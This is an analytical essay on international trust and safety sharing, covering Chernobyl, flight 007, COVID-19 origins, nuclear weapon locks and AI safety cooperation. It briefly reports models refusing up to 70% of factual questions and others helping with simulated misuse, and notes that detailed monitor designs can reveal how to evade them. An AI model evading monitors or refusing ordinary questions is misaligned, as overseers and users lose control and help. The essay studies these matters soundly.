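On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine during a test of its emergency power supply. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days. Scientists in Sweden detected radioactive dust and worked out most of what had happened. According to Savranskaya's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020), the CIA learned of the accident from Sweden on 28 April. Soviet television announced the accident the same day in a four-sentence statement, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, that didn't mention radiation.

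On 5 May the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, criticised Moscow for failing to inform other countries about the Chernobyl accident (Reagan Library, 1986). Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied on television nine days later. He called Western news coverage and government statements "a mountain of lies" and cited exaggerated reports of thousands of deaths (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Says the 'Worst Is Over,' Blasts West 'Lies'*). Yet both sides offered to cooperate in the same remarks. The G7 asked for a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, and Gorbachev made suggestions about reactor safety. The White House rejected his charges but said his suggestions deserved "the most serious consideration" (Reagan Library, 1986).

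On 3 July the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, heard from the commission that had investigated the Chernobyl explosion. The transcript, the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), shows what Soviet leaders knew before their experts briefed the rest of the world. Boris Shcherbina, who led the commission, mainly blamed the staff, but he also described serious faults in the RBMK reactor, including that extra steam in the core could speed up the nuclear reaction.

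Another fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction. Each rod had a section of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly became stronger. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a power surge.

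Soviet experts gave their account in Vienna that August, at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert*, they admitted that the reactor tended to race out of control under some conditions, but said that operators' errors and deliberate violations had started the accident. Western officials praised their candour, although Time's *We Are Still Not Satisfied* describes mistrust among the delegates. The Soviet experts did not reveal the fault in the rods. Officials may also have removed about six pages on radioactivity over Belarus just before the meeting, according to the physicist Richard Wilson, as reported by Kyiv Post.

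The IAEA's safety advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and largely repeated it in a report that September. Their second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), put much more weight on the reactor's design. It found that some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, nothing had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authorised them to disable the emergency cooling system. But the advisers did not clear the operators, who had changed the test procedure on the spot with the reactor in a condition nobody had planned for.

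Outsiders helped to uncover the fault in the rods. After the Vienna meeting, analysts used the Soviet data to model the accident, and some found that the known causes did not produce a large enough surge. They suggested the rods as another cause, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Moscow's partial disclosure had given other countries enough information to find some of what it had left out.

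Soviet engineers had discovered the same fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's director told the Politburo that staff at his plant hadn't known about it. According to the IAEA, the Soviet Union had also failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

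These failures recurred because people did not learn from earlier ones, as expected from the argument's third claim. But most of the failures to communicate were between organisations in the same country. Cold War rivalry may have contributed indirectly, since the ministry responsible for the reactor's design also built Soviet nuclear weapons and was used to secrecy.

There is some evidence that Soviet leaders feared foreign criticism. Shcherbina told the Politburo that experts expected an international inspection to leave the RBMK reactor "ostracized". Even so, he reported that repairs had begun, including keeping more rods in the core and using more highly enriched fuel. These repairs addressed a fault that the Soviet Union did not admit abroad until the following year.

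Blaming the operators also suited people in the West. According to Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error because they wanted to reassure the public. The Japan Times (2017) reports that a secret Japanese government plan from 1 May 1986 centred on "reaffirming the necessity" of nuclear power and guided Japan's delegation at the G7 summit. The West may have distrusted Moscow too little here, because more suspicious experts might have asked about the rods sooner.

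### Why the nuclear treaties came so quickly

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on early notification of a nuclear accident and one on assistance after it. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) calls this speed unprecedented. Negotiators needed four months, partly because governments had already done much of the work. After Three Mile Island, they had considered a binding treaty but expected it to take too long, so they wrote voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985.

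The Los Angeles Times (1986) noted that the Soviet Union had helped to draft the guidelines on reporting accidents but did not give prompt warning of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Shcherbina said that the authorities hadn't realised how large the accident was or that contamination would cross the border. This may be partly true, because Gorbachev asked at the Politburo meeting why the leadership had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. A government that wants to warn its neighbours still can't if its own officials don't tell it what has happened.

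Under the notification convention, a government must report an accident that could spread radiation abroad, either to the affected countries and the IAEA or to the IAEA alone, which then passes on the warning. Each member must also keep a contact point available at all hours. The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. It makes a warning easier to send and makes withholding one harder to justify, but nobody can force a government to send one. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report, and several governments refused to let an arbitrator or the International Court of Justice settle disputes about it.

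The companies and agencies that ran nuclear plants learned to cooperate more slowly. In May 1989 they met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's *Safety is everyone's business* says they did this because they realised that an event at one plant affected every plant. Lord Marshall, chairman of Britain's main electricity company, regretted that operators had "needed accidents to persuade" them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

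WANO sends engineers from one company to review another's plant. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* explains that these reviews depend on discretion and trust, because the hosts have to speak openly about their problems. This need for trust supports the weak form of claim 2, that trust makes coordination easier. But the operators set up WANO during the Cold War, because another accident anywhere would have threatened all their businesses. Much of the trust probably came from the visits.

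### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Aviation had binding international safety rules long before nuclear power did, because aircraft cross borders. One of these rules, Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, extends no-blame investigation to crashes that involve several countries. The sole objective of these investigations is to prevent future accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative.

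Blame was much harder to keep out of the investigation of flight 007. On 1 September 1983 the Boeing 747, flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, strayed about 360 miles off course over Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying in the region that night, and Soviet commanders assumed the airliner was also a reconnaissance plane.

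Four days later, in an address to the nation, Reagan (1983) called the attack a "massacre" and a "crime against humanity". Moscow first said the intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, then admitted the shooting and accused the United States of sending the airliner to spy. The Americans mistakenly said that their recordings of the Soviet pilot contained no sign of warning shots, but on 11 September the State Department released a corrected transcript in which he reported firing his cannon.

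Soviet divers recovered the airliner's two flight recorders that autumn, but Moscow kept this secret. In a December 1983 memorandum, which Russia later declassified, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, advised keeping the tapes secret because Western governments could use them to support their version of events. Soviet ships kept pretending to search. The memorandum is unusually direct evidence for claim 3, since it shows a government hiding evidence because it expected a rival to use it. But the tapes also cast doubt on Soviet claims that the crew had ignored warnings, so Moscow also had reason to fear accurate criticism.

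The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had to conduct its first inquiry without the tapes. It thought a navigational error was most likely but couldn't establish which one. The Moscow Times reported that in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin handed documents to American and Korean delegations and regretted that his country "did not tell the truth about what happened". Korean officials complained that they had received only a transcript, according to The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*.

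ICAO's governing council reopened the inquiry that December and asked for the original tapes. Russia delivered them in January 1993, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Technicians read them in France under an arrangement dating from 1983 (ICAO 1993), so a decision made at the height of the quarrel saved time a decade later. The United States supplied a National Security Agency transcript of the Soviet pilots' radio messages. In May the investigators reviewed their findings with Japanese, South Korean, Russian and American representatives, and ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) followed later that month.

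The investigators concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading instead of the programmed route and hadn't noticed for more than five hours. They also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was a spy plane without making every effort to identify it. The evidence didn't support the accusations that the airliner was spying or that the Soviet commanders had knowingly attacked a passenger flight, which were the worst each side had made.

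Governments had already improved safety without the tapes. In May 1984 ICAO's members, including the Soviet Union and the United States, unanimously adopted Article 3 bis, an amendment to the Chicago Convention that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to set up direct links between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. Reagan also promised civil aircraft free use of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, once it was complete. These measures were useful whatever had sent flight 007 off course, so governments didn't have to agree on the cause first.

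However, similar failures happened before and after flight 007. In 1978 a Soviet fighter fired on another Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing two passengers, and the Soviet government kept that aircraft's recorders too. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. By then most countries had accepted the principle of Article 3 bis, but a rule against shooting at airliners can't prevent an attack when the crew misidentifies its target.

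Rising trust may explain why Yeltsin released the tapes, since relations between Moscow and Washington were far better in 1992 than in 1983. But he also had political reasons to expose a Soviet lie, and could do so without taking responsibility for it. The case can't show whether the Soviet leaders of 1983 would have released the tapes if they had trusted the United States more.

### The dispute over the origins of COVID-19

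Governments had rules for reporting outbreaks before COVID-19. China concealed the extent of SARS, a related disease, for months in 2002 and 2003. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) strengthened the International Health Regulations, which require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak could become an international emergency.

The rules worked only partly. On 31 December 2019 the WHO found a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and had to ask China for details. A few days later police reprimanded a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. On 11 January the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the virus's genome through a colleague in Sydney without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Vaccine designers used the genome within days, and the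 first trial in people began in March. Scientists in different countries trusted each other enough to share the most useful information even though China's government hadn't approved.

American and Chinese officials soon blamed each other's countries for Covid-19. President Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan.

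In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China's ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef, and in May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. Restrictions on wine, coal and other goods followed. China said it was responding to unfair pricing and other trade problems, and its barley investigation had begun in 2018. But the ambassador's warning and the number of products involved make it hard to believe that Australia's call for an inquiry played no part.

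The same month, China supported a resolution at the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, that called for an evaluation of the international response and a search for the animal source. It was willing to accept an inquiry in which it had a say. In March 2021, a team of Chinese and international scientists reported that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely". But the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the possibility needed more investigation and that the international scientists had had trouble getting raw data. In July, China rejected a plan for a second phase of the investigation that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

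The WHO then set up a new group of advisers on the origins of pathogens. In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident. China had not given it hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.

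This uncertainty affects prevention. The priority is to control the trade in live animals if the virus came from a market, and to make research safer if it came from a laboratory. Governments can do both without knowing the answer, just as they could protect stray airliners before they had the tapes from flight 007. But traders and researchers will each find it easier to resist expensive rules while they can point to the other explanation.

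Chinese officials withheld information in the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak, before any foreign government had accused them, and they had done the same with SARS, when relations with the United States were better. Local officials had reason to fear their superiors in Beijing, and Beijing had reason to fear public anger at home. More trust between China and the United States would not have removed either fear. Foreign accusations probably did make the secrecy worse, since China's refusal in 2021 came after a year of threats and demands for compensation.

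Governments can also punish a country for openness when they are not hostile to it. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron coronavirus variant. Within days many countries, including friendly ones, banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for its skill at detecting new variants. A government that remembers this might delay reporting the next variant even if it trusts the other countries.

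The quarrel also damaged the WHO, through which countries share warnings of outbreaks. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the organisation, citing its handling of the pandemic and its failure to show independence from the political influence of member states. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. American scientists can still talk to foreign colleagues, but their government no longer has a vote on how the WHO deals with outbreaks.

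### Sharing viruses in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples of the virus to the WHO's laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine without permission, and that Indonesians might not be able to afford such vaccines. The refusal made it harder for scientists elsewhere to tell whether the virus was becoming more dangerous to people.

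Some of Indonesia's distrust was warranted, because vaccine supplies in a pandemic would be limited and rich countries had already arranged to buy much of them. Contracts helped where reassurance would have changed little. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that receive the samples sign contracts promising part of their vaccines, medicines or other products in return, so Indonesia no longer had to rely entirely on the goodwill of foreign companies. Manufacturers also help pay for the WHO's flu monitoring network.

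The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to COVID-19. The pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to create a similar exchange for other pathogens. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, while the United States took no part. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it for free.

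The agreement left the details of the exchange to an annex. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, which it aimed to do by May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The main dispute over the annex has been between poorer countries, which want guaranteed benefits before they share samples, and richer countries with large drug companies. Both distrust and a real disagreement over money contribute to this dispute. The rivalry between the United States and China is not the main obstacle.

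### Rules, trust and the cost of admitting fault

In the two older cases, new rules came well before the most important evidence.

| Event | New international rules | Evidence reaching outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 007, September 1983 | Article 3 bis adopted, May 1984 | Recorder tapes, January 1993 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions adopted, September 1986 | Rod fault acknowledged, 1987 |
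| COVID-19, December 2019 | Pandemic agreement adopted, May 2025 | Early sequences and laboratory information still missing, June 2025 |

Countries can blame each other and still learn from a disaster. The Cold War governments accused each other in public while they negotiated, because a warning about radiation or a stray airliner would help both sides and require little of the sender. This is what the trust threshold predicts for undemanding coordination. Admitting the cause of a disaster is harder for a government, and blame can make it harder still. No country formally claimed compensation from the Soviet Union for Chernobyl, which made it easier for Soviet experts to be fairly open in Vienna. China, by contrast, has faced lawsuits over COVID-19, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Missouri ordered it to pay about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment.

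Rules made beforehand helped, but they rarely forced anyone to reveal a damaging secret, and the Soviet and Chinese governments ignored or resisted them when they had the most to hide. The reporting guidelines did not make the Soviet Union give prompt warning in 1986, though they did let negotiators write a treaty in four months. The health regulations did not make China open its laboratories.

Annex 13 has worked better for ordinary crashes, even between the United States and China. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 belonging to China Eastern Airlines crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Relations between the two countries were poor, but because the aircraft was American-made, the rule entitled the United States to take part without either government first having to decide whether it trusted the other. American investigators travelled to China, and specialists in Washington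 helped recover data from the flight recorders. But China still controlled what the investigation published, and it had not released a final report by the third anniversary of the crash.

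## When have rivals shared safety technology?

Rivals have shared simple safety ideas even while deeply distrusting each other. In the best-studied nuclear cases, however, the United States shared complex safety methods only with Russia, after scientists from the two countries had begun working together. AI developers in China and the West have so far followed a similar pattern, publishing their safety principles but keeping much of their practical know-how to themselves.

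Sharing a safety method is harder for a government than sharing warnings and accident data, as happened after Chernobyl and flight 007. A safety method helps a rival control a dangerous technology, and the rival may then use that technology more.

### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

In the 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals but not others. This is puzzling because a nuclear state has good reason to want all its enemies' weapons under firm control. A missile does the same damage whether a president or a rogue officer launches it. Ding compared four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

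The study centres on permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Senior commanders release the code only when they authorise the weapon's use. American interest in such locks grew after members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960 and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe.

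The first permissive action links (PALs) were fairly simple electromechanical locks that engineers could add to existing nuclear weapons. Later versions had longer codes, sat deep inside the weapon and could disable it after several wrong attempts. An engineer needs to know a good deal about how the weapon works to build one of these later locks or explain it properly.

The United States passed on the basic idea to the Soviet Union in 1962 and 1963. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions against unauthorised use in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Trust between the two governments was very low, but sharing the idea required very little of it. The idea of a lock whose code stays with senior commanders can be stated in a sentence and reveals nothing about the design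 of a warhead. Soviet engineers could build their own version without using American parts or relying on American promises, and the United States would lose nothing if they ignored the idea.

The Soviet Union put coded locks on its nuclear weapons, but it is hard to know how much the American hint influenced that decision. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep junior officers from controlling the weapons.

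### Why complex methods need more trust

Complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully write down and that they pass on by working together. A manual can describe a lock that should fail safely in a fire, but judging whether a particular lock will do so takes experience of tests, including the ones that went wrong. To share such technology, the two sides' engineers therefore have to meet repeatedly and talk freely, which worries governments when those engineers design nuclear weapons.

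Both sides also risk exposing weaknesses. A country that wants help guarding its warheads has to explain how it guards them now and where the guards or locks might fail. The country giving the help may have to reveal how someone could defeat its own locks. An enemy could use either kind of information to plan sabotage or theft.

The recipient may also fear that the maker has hidden a way to disable the weapon, a possibility it can't rule out without fully understanding the device. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected this of American technology for their warheads. Chinese regulators raised a similar concern about AI chips in July 2025, when they summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any.

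Ding argues that cooperation between technical experts can overcome these obstacles, because scientists who work together learn whom they can trust and how to discuss a problem without revealing secrets. The need for this cooperation depends on how complex the technology is.

| | Little technical cooperation | Strong technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Soviet Union, 1962–63: shared | None of the four cases |
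| Complex technology | China, 1990–99: withheld; Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

### China, Pakistan and Russia

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear scientists to the years after the political opening of the early 1970s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recalls that the United States led in every part of the field, while China had come late to all of it and was eager to learn. In the mid-1990s, American weapons laboratories began regular exchanges with their Chinese counterparts on protecting nuclear material and on technology for arms control, but the United States still withheld complex permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

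In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The exchanges between the laboratories stopped. Some American scientists thought the report overstated what China had gained from spying, but by then few people in Washington wanted to defend visits between weapons designers.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They debated whether to share permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, but decided against it. The United States did provide help that didn't involve the warheads themselves, including, according to the New York Times, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. American weapons scientists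 had never worked as closely with Pakistani weapons scientists as they had with Russian ones.

The United States worked jointly with Russia before the most sensitive sharing began. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking compliance with a limit on testing. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the two American laboratories that design warheads visited their Russian counterparts in cities that had been closed to foreigners. The two governments signed an agreement to exchange information about warhead safety and security in December 1994. In the following years, American experts shared methods far more complex than the lock McNaughton had described.

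### How much can four cases show?

Comparing Russia with China is the best test of Ding's explanation, because both cases involved complex technology, the same giver and the same decade. But helping Russia also had different benefits and risks for the United States than helping China. Russia had inherited tens of thousands of warheads from the Soviet Union, which had just collapsed, and some of the people guarding its nuclear material were not being paid. It also knew about as much as the United States about designing warheads, so it had little to learn from anything an American engineer accidentally revealed. China had a small arsenal under firm control and much more to learn. An American official who trusted both countries equally could still have chosen to help only Russia.

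Legal restrictions might have stopped the United States from sharing PALs with Pakistan even if the two countries' scientists had long trusted each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any country acquire nuclear weapons or control over them, except the five that had tested one before 1967. Those five include Russia and China but not Pakistan. The New York Times reported that officials cited legal restrictions when they decided not to share PALs.

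The United States was the giver in all four cases and was usually ahead in the technology, so the cases can't show whether a country that is behind would share a safety method with the leader, or whether equals would exchange them. The simple technology dates from the 1960s and all the complex technology from the 1990s or later, so the first case differs from the others in more than complexity.

Trust between scientists is hard to separate from the sharing it is supposed to explain. Engineers who explain a complex lock to foreign colleagues are already cooperating closely, and their trust grows as they do it. The joint work in Russia began with less sensitive matters, which is some evidence that trust helped produce the later sharing, but it also supports the objection that trust follows from cooperation.

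RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends that American and Chinese AI experts build relationships now, and gives prior engagement much of the credit for the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union. Ding's comparison supports the recommendation, but mainly because of what happened with Russia in the 1990s. Relationships mattered little to the sharing of PALs in 1962 because the idea was so simple.

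Trust between scientists also does little to protect cooperation from politics. The Cox report ended the exchanges with China within months, and at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea, Russia turned away most American help with securing its nuclear material. Some of the personal ties survived. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme of joint technical work between Stanford University and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. The programme built on long relationships between scientists and included work on protecting nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists.

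The two governments also opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial "Track II" dialogue at the centre in July 2026, but experts can't share anything secret without their governments.

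### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

AI safety also includes both simple ideas and methods that take years to learn. The advice to cut an AI agent off from the internet while testing it is easy to understand. Building a monitor that reliably detects when the agent misbehaves takes much more skill, and an engineer who explains the monitor in detail may also reveal how to evade it.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues sorted areas of research by risk in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opening for sabotage. They rated discoveries that help everyone separately from those that help a rival catch up, because a government may mind the first kind much less.

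| Area of research | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

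Protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals because writing them mostly involves organising existing knowledge. Two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how a developer should set its risk thresholds, without showing each other a model. The main danger is that states and companies could use a body that drafts safety protocols to favour their own industries, as they have sometimes done with international standards.

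Verification research is also a good candidate for cooperation, because checking a claim about a system doesn't usually improve the system. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival that helps to design a checking device could hide a back door in it and then fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This addresses the fear of a hidden switch better than anything weapons engineers could offer, since they couldn't publish the design of a warhead lock.

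Infrastructure here includes shared computing power and testing software. A partner could divert computers meant for safety research to other work, or tamper with shared software. The risk varies a lot. For example, general software for running tests reveals much less than a jointly run data centre.

Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are riskier than they look. Testers need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and the same techniques make the model more useful. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A good test for dangerous skills also gives anyone who wants a model to have those skills a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in jointly testing for false or biased answers, or in evaluating the systems that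 monitor a model.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperating in each area, not the benefits. Protocols might be the safest thing to share because a competent developer would learn the least from them. That would fit the nuclear cases, where the United States found it easiest to share the idea Soviet engineers could most easily have thought of on their own.

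American and Chinese researchers already have a good deal of contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and that it remained so in the later years for which they have complete data. Most of the American papers, though, have no foreign co-author. The academics who write together may also lack the most important know-how, since companies build the strongest models and do much of the testing.

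### Does a safer rival become a stronger one?

RAND sets out the case against sharing technical safety methods with China. Its example of a dual-use method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique can make a model more polite and less willing to help criminals, but it also makes the model more useful, and it works equally well for teaching the views of the Chinese Communist Party. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, has occasionally given engineers ideas for more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy enough advanced chips.

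Better safety technology can also encourage risk. RAND compares providing it to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which might lead the driver to go faster. American officials feared that secure locks would make Pakistan's leaders comfortable keeping weapons closer to launch. Suppose a lock halves the chance of an accident with each weapon that is ready to fire, but its owner then keeps three times as many ready. The total chance of an accident rises by about half. Similarly, an army with more reliable AI might put it in charge of more decisions before it was reliable enough to make them.

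One reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will soon discover most of these methods anyway. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. The reply is strongest for methods that are already public and weaker for unpublished ways of testing or monitoring the newest models. For example, American researchers published the main papers on learning from human feedback years ago, and Chinese developers use it routinely, so a joint workshop on it would teach them little.

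RAND proposes avoiding technical matters and discussing how to manage risk, where to set limits on dangerous capabilities and how to run a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations required some form of it as of January 2025, and American regulators had less experience with it. Bucknall and colleagues would also include technical research on verification, but they agree with RAND that sharing evaluations can be risky.

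Both proposals reduce the trust that sharing requires by choosing the topic carefully. Suppose that a safer rival is worth 1 to the state that shares a method, and that the state loses k if the rival uses the method to get ahead. If p is the probability that the rival won't do so, sharing is worthwhile when

1 ≥ (1 − p)k,

or p ≥ 1 − 1/k. If the loss would be 10, the state needs to be 90% confident in its rival. If it would be 2, the state needs to be only 50% confident, and if it would be 1 or less, sharing pays whatever the rival intends. A cautious choice of topic can therefore do as much as a large rise in trust. It may also leave out the methods that would make the rival much safer, in which case the benefit falls too.

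### What Chinese and Western developers have in common

In April 2025, researchers from China, the United States and other countries met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of the AI safety problems they thought most needed research. They grouped the problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition that July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group.

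The new edition adds a fourth group of problems, on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, because the contributors concluded that prevention alone wasn't working. Some of their priorities would require sharing, such as common filters to keep information useful for weapons out of training data, and shared reports of serious cyber incidents involving AI. A companion report draws on the practices of leading developers to set out ten principles for managing AI agents. They include giving an agent only the access its task needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

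This is more agreement than relations between Washington and Beijing would suggest, but it covers only which questions to study. The contributors make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which includes much of the know-how in company laboratories. They also think developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. If so, sharing more methods would not have stopped those incidents.

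Chinese and Western developers' safety frameworks have also become more alike. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a framework structured much like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and it covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Seventeen Chinese companies had already signed safety commitments organised by a think tank under China's industry ministry. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined American and European companies in making safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

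This counts against claim 4 in its simplest form. Chinese developers can copy a good idea from a published American framework without trusting the company that wrote it, just as Soviet engineers could copy the idea of a lock. The resemblance between the frameworks shows less about what developers do. Two companies can both promise to stop at a dangerous level of biological capability and then test for it so differently that one stops much sooner. To notice this, an outsider would need to see the tests, the results and the reasoning behind borderline decisions. Distrust could easily block that kind of sharing, although trade secrets might block it even between companies that trust each other.

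### What competing AI companies share

American AI companies compete fiercely, but they operate under the same laws and hire each other's staff. If they also struggle to share safety methods, distrust between countries can't be the only obstacle.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards to make the testing easier, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

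Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated on this despite a quarrel. The month the results came out, news emerged that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

A more formal arrangement between OpenAI and Anthropic failed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to an agreement. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have tested the other's commercial models for flaws and dangers. It would have excluded unreleased models, and both companies would have promised not to keep the other's data.

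Nobody has explained publicly why the deal fell through. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors, suggests two obstacles. One is distillation, in which a company uses a stronger model's answers to train a cheaper one that imitates it. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this, but each company would have had to take the other's word for it. The other is liability. If a company released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger, there would be a written record of the warning for anyone who later sued. Elon Musk, who had suggested similar mutual testing, said the liability "would be enormous". Ehsan is speculating about the motives, but a company could have either worry even about a competitor it considered perfectly honest.

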